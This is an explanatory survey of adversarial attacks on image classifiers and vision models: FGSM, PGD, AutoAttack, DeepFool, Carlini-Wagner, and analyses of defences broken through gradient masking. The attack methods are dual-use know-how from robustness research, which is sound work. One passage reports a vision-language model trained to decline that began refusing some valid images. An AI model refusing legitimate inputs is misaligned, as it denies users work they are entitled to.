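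The images the search finds depend on how it encodes them. The direct encoding stores separate numbers for every pixel, which start as random noise and mutate independently. The indirect encoding is a small pattern-generating network called a CPPN, which takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. Mutations change the CPPN's connections and functions, so they affect many pixels at once. For instance, passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the picture symmetrical, and passing the vertical one through a sine wave makes it repeat. People had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures on the website Picbreeder, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped evolution would produce them here too.

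On MNIST, images evolved with either the direct or the CPPN encoding reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, though they looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the directly encoded images reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although they did reach 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives the network's median confidence on real validation photographs it classified correctly as 86.7%.

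A third method starts from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and repeatedly uses gradients to change the pixels in the direction that raises the chosen class's probability. It also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Adding terms that favour smoother images made the results easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

The CPPN images did share some features with the classes they were assigned to. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that networks learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects. To be assigned to a class, an image only has to contain the features that distinguish that class from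 the others.

Adding a class for fooling images and retraining did not protect the MNIST network. After fifteen rounds of evolving new images and adding them to the training set, fooling images made up about a quarter of the set, but evolution still produced new ones with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the new class. It had learned to detect CPPN images, and might not detect meaningless images made in other ways.

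Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such elaborate searches were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They used an older term, "rubbish class", for inputs that belong to none of a model's categories. They fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever any class got a probability above 0.5. A deep network erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its mistakes. Shallow softmax regression, a linear model, erred on 59.8%. On CIFAR-10, they tried to produce a chosen class by adding one gradient step to a noise sample. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes.

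About half the values in a Gaussian sample are negative, though, and MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1, so those inputs are not possible MNIST images. They also lie unusually far from the training data.

### Why confidence means little far from the data

Softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores. A high probability means that one class scored well above the others, but the input may not resemble any of them. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier learns to estimate p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, but not p(x), the probability of seeing such an image at all.

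In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a network's confidence can approach 100% as an input moves away from the training data. A network built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, t), divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input x multiplied by a growing number α eventually enters one region and stays there. The score of class k is then α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed, so the top class's lead grows linearly with α. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the top class gets a probability of 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

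The result holds for almost every x, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Rescaling the scores before the softmax, a common way of correcting overconfidence, only delays the effect. RBF networks, which use the same similarity measure as RBF SVMs, instead give all classes about equal probability far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues got a 0% error rate on Gaussian rubbish with an RBF network, but found that shallow RBF networks generalise poorly and deep ones are hard to train.

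The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Even so, when Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident and then clipped them to the valid pixel range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

Training can reduce the problem for bounded images. If the loss also penalises confidence on noise, a CIFAR-10 network's average top confidence on noise falls from 82.5% to 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. However, an attacker who adjusts the noise within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 can raise it to 98.5%. Hein and colleagues therefore search during training for the nearby input with the highest confidence, which keeps the figure under attack at 11.2% without raising the test error. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, average confidence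 was 76.4% with or without this training.

### Recent models

Many newer image models have no softmax over a fixed list of classes. CLIP, for example, maps images and captions to vectors and scores a match by the cosine of the angle between them. Even a good match usually scores only about 0.3, and Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, reasoned that an unnatural image might score higher. They optimised a single image for 25 ImageNet classes at once, and it outscored 99.92% of the validation photographs of those classes. An image made using only CLIP's scores outscored 97.92%. Moving the image and caption vectors closer together reduced the 99.92% to 3.2%, but a new image made against the modified model still outscored 63.2% of the photographs.

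The images can also be almost empty. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) start from a white canvas, repeatedly change one colour value of one pixel at random, and keep each change that raises the similarity to a chosen target. After 50,000 attempts, they have altered about 0.3% of the values for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and the model ranks the intended class first out of 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The figure is 85.8% for DINOv3, which learns from images without captions. Images made for one model transfer only weakly to the other.

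Models that answer questions about pictures can fail on meaningless input without any attack. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that when such models get no image, they may describe one anyway, in the same terms they use for real images. They are partly guessing from the question, so this fault differs from that of a misled image classifier. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains a model to refuse in these cases. The training eliminated made-up answers to blank images, but some remained when the image was of the right kind but not the one the question was about. The model also began to refuse some valid images.

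## Gradient attacks within a fixed budget

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because, in a model with many inputs, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. This explanation was simpler than the earlier idea that adversarial examples are rare but dense points, and it led them to an attack that computes a single gradient. Most later fixed-budget attacks repeat or refine that step.

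### The linear argument

For a linear score w·x, as in the three-feature example, the best perturbation η within an L-infinity budget of ε moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then rises by w·η = εΣ|wᵢ|, or εmn if there are n inputs and the weights have an average magnitude of m. The effect on the score grows with n, even though the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε.

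A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight of a linear classifier has magnitude 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9. With two classes, that raises a probability of 50% to 99.7%. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.01 × √150,528/255 ≈ 0.015. For n values, the ratio between the two score changes is √n, here about 388.

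The growth with n, the number of inputs, depends on the weights not shrinking as n rises. If doubling the number of inputs halved the weights, the attacker would gain nothing from the extra inputs.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but many of their units behave almost linearly, because that makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack on a linear model should therefore work on a network too. Close to x, the loss is approximately

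J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇ₓJ(x, y)·η.

The gradient now takes the place of w, so by the same argument the best perturbation within the budget is the sign of the gradient times ε:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds a perturbation that exactly maximizes the loss within the budget. Let g = w·x + b, let y be +1 or −1, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so that the probability of the true class is σ(yg). The loss is log(1 + e^(−yg)), which rises as yg falls, and its gradient with respect to x is −yσ(−yg)w. Since σ is always positive, the sign of the gradient is −y·sign(w) at every x. The FGSM step therefore lowers yg by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any perturbation within the budget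 can. When logistic regression was used to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

The table gives the FGSM results on other models. Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. A maxout network is built from units that output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Data | ε | Error, % | Average confidence when wrong, % |
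|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4 | 1.2 |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15 | 96.6 |

A budget of 0.25 on MNIST is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this budget by noting that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits easily. They also showed an ImageNet photograph that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, misclassified after an invisible change of 0.007 per value.

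### How far linearity explains the problem

Several of these results support the linear explanation. Softmax regression is the most linear of the MNIST models in the table and has the highest error, while the RBF network, which is far from linear, assigns very low confidence to its mistakes. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the FGSM direction, a maxout network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines. The explanation also implies that training on random noise should give little protection, because noise rarely points in a harmful direction. A maxout network trained with random changes of ±0.25 to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

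The comparison between models is biased towards the theory, though, because FGSM works best on linear models. A deep network may have lower error partly because the attack is weaker against it.

Adversarial examples also have causes other than linearity, since the tree ensembles that Kantchelian and colleagues tested were easier to fool than linear models. In a tree, a tiny change in one feature can have a large effect even if the others stay the same. The linear argument shows that a simple model can be vulnerable, but not that making a model less linear will protect it.

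### Taking many small steps

If networks were linear, one FGSM step would be enough. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead used a basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step with a small step size α and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, they clipped every pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 255. With α = 1, they took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps for a budget of ε = 8. That was enough to reach the edge of the allowed region while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

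Raising the loss of the true class on ImageNet often only makes the network confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of sled dog. The paper therefore adds a targeted variant, in which each step lowers the loss for the class that the network considers least likely for the original image.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured the accuracy of Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, under these attacks. They tested a normally trained version and one trained on single-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with budgets on the 0-to-255 scale. Without an attack, both versions were about 78% accurate.

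| Training | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One step, least likely class | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Normal | Basic iterative | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Normal | Iterative, least likely class | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| On one-step examples | One step, least likely class | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| On one-step examples | Basic iterative | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
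| On one-step examples | Iterative, least likely class | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The first row shows that the linear approximation becomes inaccurate at larger budgets. An attacker with a budget of 16 can use any perturbation available at 8, so an optimal attack would never do worse with the larger budget. The one-step attack does slightly worse at 16 because a gradient computed at the original image doesn't reliably predict how the loss changes that far away. The strongest attack took many steps towards the least likely class. At ε = 8, it left the normally trained network 1.8% accurate, compared with 27.2% for a single step towards that class and 26.4% for many steps that only raised the loss of the true class.

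### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the basic iterative method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of optimising under constraints. Their version starts from a random point:

1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the loss gradient there and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
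3. Project the result back into the allowed region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points if the computing budget permits, and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model.

Under L-infinity, projection is just clipping. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. If the search has reached 107 and the gradient points up, the step gives 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. Under L2, the projection shortens a perturbation that is too long until its length is ε. (The method is called descent because optimisers usually minimise, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

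Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on networks they had trained on PGD examples. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01, the network was 95.6% accurate under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The allowed range for a pixel is up to 0.6 wide, so 40 steps of 0.01 cannot always move a pixel from one edge to the other. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 and α = 2, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

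#### Do all starts lead to the same place?

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so gradient ascent could easily stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region would be, which indicates that the search was finding many separate maxima with similar losses.

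Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would also resist every other attack of that kind. They acknowledged that much higher, isolated maxima could exist, but said that gradient methods seemed unlikely to find them.

The experiment shows that a single run of PGD on these networks rarely ended with a much lower loss than other runs. But all 100,000 runs used the same search, so they can fail in the same way. If the gradient is zero throughout the region, they will all end with similar losses because none of them can increase the loss. A small difference in loss can also decide whether an image close to the decision boundary is misclassified. On the MNIST network, 20 restarts lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%, despite the similar final losses.

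### When an attack fails but the model is not safe

Kurakin and colleagues found that some networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute a perturbation simple enough that a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. They call this effect **label leaking**. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. For one-step tests, they recommend using the network's predicted class instead of the true label.

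A later check of the adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues revealed 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed them because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks prevented.

A one-step test can overstate robustness even when the attack does not use the true label. The Inception network trained on one-step examples kept 73.9% accuracy at ε = 16 against the attack used in its training, which does not use the true label, but 1.5% against the iterative version of that attack. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that training on FGSM examples with large budgets gave no robustness to PGD.

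#### A loss that goes flat

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced another failure to the cross-entropy loss. If zᵢ is the score of class i and pᵢ its probability, the gradient of the loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, with the sum over i ≠ y.

When the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the gradient is nearly zero. The gradient's sign does not depend on its size, but it gives no direction once the computer has rounded the gradient to zero.

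An attack's gradient can vanish without any change in what the network predicts. Suppose the correct class's score is 2 higher than that of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 88%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every decision the same but increases the lead to 200. The rival's probability is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small to store in single precision, so the computed gradient is zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

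#### Defences that hide their gradients

A model has **masked gradients** if its gradients are useless to an attacker, but it may still have adversarial examples everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design made the gradients useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the budgets the designers had set.

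They distinguish three ways in which gradients become useless, each with its own remedy:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds pixel values before classifying the image. The attacker runs the defence normally on the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the step only cleans the image slightly, the attacker can treat it as if it returned its input unchanged.
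- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random changes at test time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence runs a long chain of computations, such as an optimisation of its own. The attacker can search over a different set of variables that avoids differentiating through the chain.

The table compares accuracy, in per cent, in the designers' own tests with accuracy under the new attacks.

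| Defence | What it does before classifying | Designers' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards ones that a generative model finds likely | 46 | 9 |

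Averaging the gradient over many random choices reduced the accuracy of the random resizing defence to zero, although its designers had called such an attack "computationally impossible". Another randomised defence, which switches off some of the network's units, also fell to 0% accuracy when the attack averaged ten gradients at each of many steps. Its designers had tested it with only one gradient step. The attack on Defense-GAN was the only one that partly failed, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST.

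The network with thermometer encoding reached 30% accuracy, compared with about 47% for adversarial training on ordinary images at the same budget, because its designers had trained it against a weak attack. PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for it.

Seven out of nine isn't a rate for the field as a whole, because all nine defences come from a single conference and the study left out defences with proofs.

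Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack has been blocked by poor gradients:

- one step does better than many;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' results. Examples transferred from another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Checking for these signs may not reveal every case of masking. An automatic check in *Auto-ART* (2026), a robustness testing tool, detected 11 of 12 known cases, but the true detection rate is uncertain because the sample is so small.

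### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein argue that researchers kept overestimating robustness because each defence required retuning the attack. They set out to build a test that needs no tuning, starting with the step size and the loss.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, so the search can move across the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the previous check, unless the step size was halved at that check. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each update also keeps part of the previous one, a technique called momentum.

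Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached, whichever fixed step size they chose. The similar losses that Mądry and colleagues found therefore do not mean that PGD had found the highest losses.

To replace cross-entropy, Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest zᵢ with i ≠ y)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a model can't flatten this loss just by inflating its scores. The loss becomes positive only when the model is wrong.

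The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% across 43 models. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the DLR loss.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
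3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for every model but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, it was 0.03 points higher, and that model's designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

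The next table shows why the test needs different kinds of attack. It gives accuracy in per cent for two models from Mądry and colleagues and three other CIFAR-10 models, which are labelled by the first author of the paper that proposed them. The budget is 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published figure |
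|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Someone who attacked the Pang model with cross-entropy alone would conclude that it was almost perfectly robust, although its robust accuracy is zero. On the Xiao model, FAB failed completely, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did best. Square Attack also beat both forms of Auto-PGD on the MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues. Their conjecture was only about gradient attacks, so this result doesn't refute it, but it shows that those attacks had missed some adversarial examples.

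For defences with random components, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step and leave out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can make them fail. Robust accuracy was again lower than published in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. Unlike the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, it cannot take account of how a particular defence works.

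### The RobustBench figures

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, supplemented by outside attacks adapted to individual models. It excludes some defences that standard attacks handle badly, including classifiers whose gradients are zero. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with a budget of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255.

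The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's original test had a robust accuracy of 59.5%. By October 2020, the top entry on RobustBench had 65.87%, with 91.10% on unaltered images. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2026 page that collects results from the benchmark, ranks two models from 2023 highest, one from Peng and colleagues with 71.1% and one from Wang and colleagues with 70.7%. The first of these still gets almost three images in ten wrong, either before the attack or because of it. The page has only three entries, while RobustBench also includes models from 2024, so the highest robust accuracy on the benchmark may be above 71.1%.

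On ImageNet, the choice of attack still affects how models rank. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench models on 1,000 images with both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Among eleven of the models, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 53.6% and was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than under PGD. A WideResNet was more accurate than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% versus 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%).

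Results at one perturbation budget can understate how much two defenses differ at another. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared PGD training on CIFAR-10 with FreeAT, a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.0% with PGD training and 40.2% with FreeAT. At 16/255, it was 22.3% with PGD training and 0% with FreeAT.

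## Finding the smallest perturbation, or the fewest pixels

Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest adversarial perturbation of an input, so they need no preset limit on its size. The size of the perturbation they find measures how robust the model is on that input. Some of these attacks repeatedly apply the exact solution for a linear classifier to a deep network.

### The distance to a linear boundary

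For example, suppose a classifier has two features, x and y, and the score 3x + 4y − 5. At the point (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the attacker must lower it by 8 to reach the decision boundary. The table gives the smallest perturbation that does this under each of three norms.

| Norm | Best perturbation | Size | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.96, −1.28) | 1.6 | 8/√(3² + 4²) |
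| L-infinity | (−8/7, −8/7) | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | 8/(3 + 4) |
| L1 | (0, −2) | 2 | 8/4 |

The L1 answer is also the cheapest change to a single coordinate, since changing x alone would take 8/3.

Each calculation divides the score by the norm of the weights (3, 4) that is dual to the norm measuring the perturbation. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation r changes the score by at most ‖w‖_q‖r‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Changing the score by 8 therefore requires ‖r‖ₚ to be at least 8/‖w‖_q, and the perturbations in the table are exactly that large. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other.

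### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat a network as if it were linear near the current image, move to the boundary of that linear model, and repeat:

1. For every other class, compute how far its score trails the current class's score, and the gradient of the difference between the two scores.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient. This estimates the L2 distance to the boundary with that class.
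3. Move straight to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. Repeat until the network's answer changes.

The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. A class that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 1 has a boundary about 2 away, while a class that trails by 3 with a gradient of length 6 has one only about 0.5 away. Because the search often ends exactly on the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. For other norms, the attack uses the dual norm of the gradient instead of its length.

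DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, partly because each step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point, which may not be the one nearest to the original image.

The table gives average perturbation sizes as a percentage of the size of the image. Both sizes are measured with the L2 norm in the L2 columns and the L-infinity norm in the L-infinity columns.

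| Network | DeepFool, L2 | FGSM, L2 | L-BFGS, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity | FGSM, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20 | 100 | 25 | 10 | 26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11 | 39 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 13 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27 | 3.5 | – | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19 | 4.7 | – | – | – |

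The L2 comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM is an L-infinity attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one FGSM perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, whereas DeepFool stopped as soon as each image crossed the boundary. Even under L-infinity, FGSM's perturbations were still about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool's main advantage over the L-BFGS attack was speed. On the Network in Network model, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for L-BFGS.

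An inaccurate distance can also mislead someone testing a defence. When the researchers trained the Network in Network model a little further on FGSM examples, measurements with FGSM overstated the gain in robustness and did not show an initial loss that appeared in measurements with DeepFool. Further training on DeepFool examples raised this model's measured robustness by about 40%, but that measurement was also made with DeepFool.

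### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the approach of the L-BFGS attack, which adds the size of the perturbation to a loss and minimises the sum. They tried seven losses and three ways of keeping pixels in range. Their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), where f(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ with i ≠ t − Z_t, −κ).

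Here Z holds the network's scores and t is the class the attacker wants.

**The margin loss.** With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the target class's score falls below the highest other score. If the target scores 2 and the best other class scores 5, f is 3. Once the target's score equals or exceeds all the others, f is zero and the attack only shrinks the perturbation. In tests with random targets, the attack always succeeded with this loss, at an average L2 distance of 3.47. It succeeded only 44% of the time when the margin was computed from probabilities instead of scores. With cross-entropy, it always succeeded but needed an average distance of 4.35.

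Losses based on probabilities work poorly because they barely change near the original image. For one such loss, Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, and the attack then does little to keep the perturbation small.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, and clipping inside the loss can leave a pixel stuck where its gradient is zero. The attack instead uses a change of variable, writing each pixel as x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and optimising w, which can take any value. This choice mattered less than the choice of loss function. Clipping after every step gave an average distance of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 from the change of variable.

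If the weight c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but with a larger perturbation than it needs. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their comparison of losses, they ran 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

When the confidence parameter κ is above zero, the attack continues until the target class leads by κ. This requires a larger perturbation but makes the example more likely to transfer to other models. Between two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20.

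The attack needs extra steps for the other two norms, L-infinity and L0. The L-infinity norm penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent alternates between pixels, reducing the change to one while the change to another grows. The attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ, and multiplies τ by 0.9 whenever all the changes are below it. For L0, the attack runs the L2 version, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, and fixes that pixel at its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails.

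Rounding the pixel values to whole numbers can undo such small perturbations. When it does, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the image fools the classifier again.

On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the closest adversarial examples found by Carlini and Wagner's attack had an average L2 distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The attack is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, but it never took more than a few minutes per image. Carlini and Wagner's averages don't quite support their claim that they could obtain any chosen label on ImageNet by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. The average L-infinity distance was 0.004, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale, for the easiest of the sampled targets, but 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the least likely class.

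### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built these attacks to test a defence that looked very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. The defence trains two networks of the same shape:

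1. Train the first network with its scores divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image, again at temperature T.
3. Train the second network to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood FGSM. The same month, Carlini and Wagner broke it on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified an existing attack by scaling the network's scores back down and making two other small changes. The modified attack made the network assign the attacker's chosen class to 96.4% of images, and it changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

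The defence worked by making the gradient too small for some attacks to use. A network trained at T = 100 learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, and at temperature 1 the softmax turns them into probabilities of almost exactly 0 and 1. Papernot and colleagues had found that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and regarded this as the source of the protection. Gradients that small usually round to zero, as they did in the model with inflated scores that Croce and Hein later examined. This stops L-BFGS and DeepFool, but an attack that uses the scores directly, instead of the probabilities, still has a usable gradient.

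The full Carlini and Wagner attacks succeeded on every image under all three norms. The table gives average distances for random targets, where L0 is the number of changed pixels.

| Network | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
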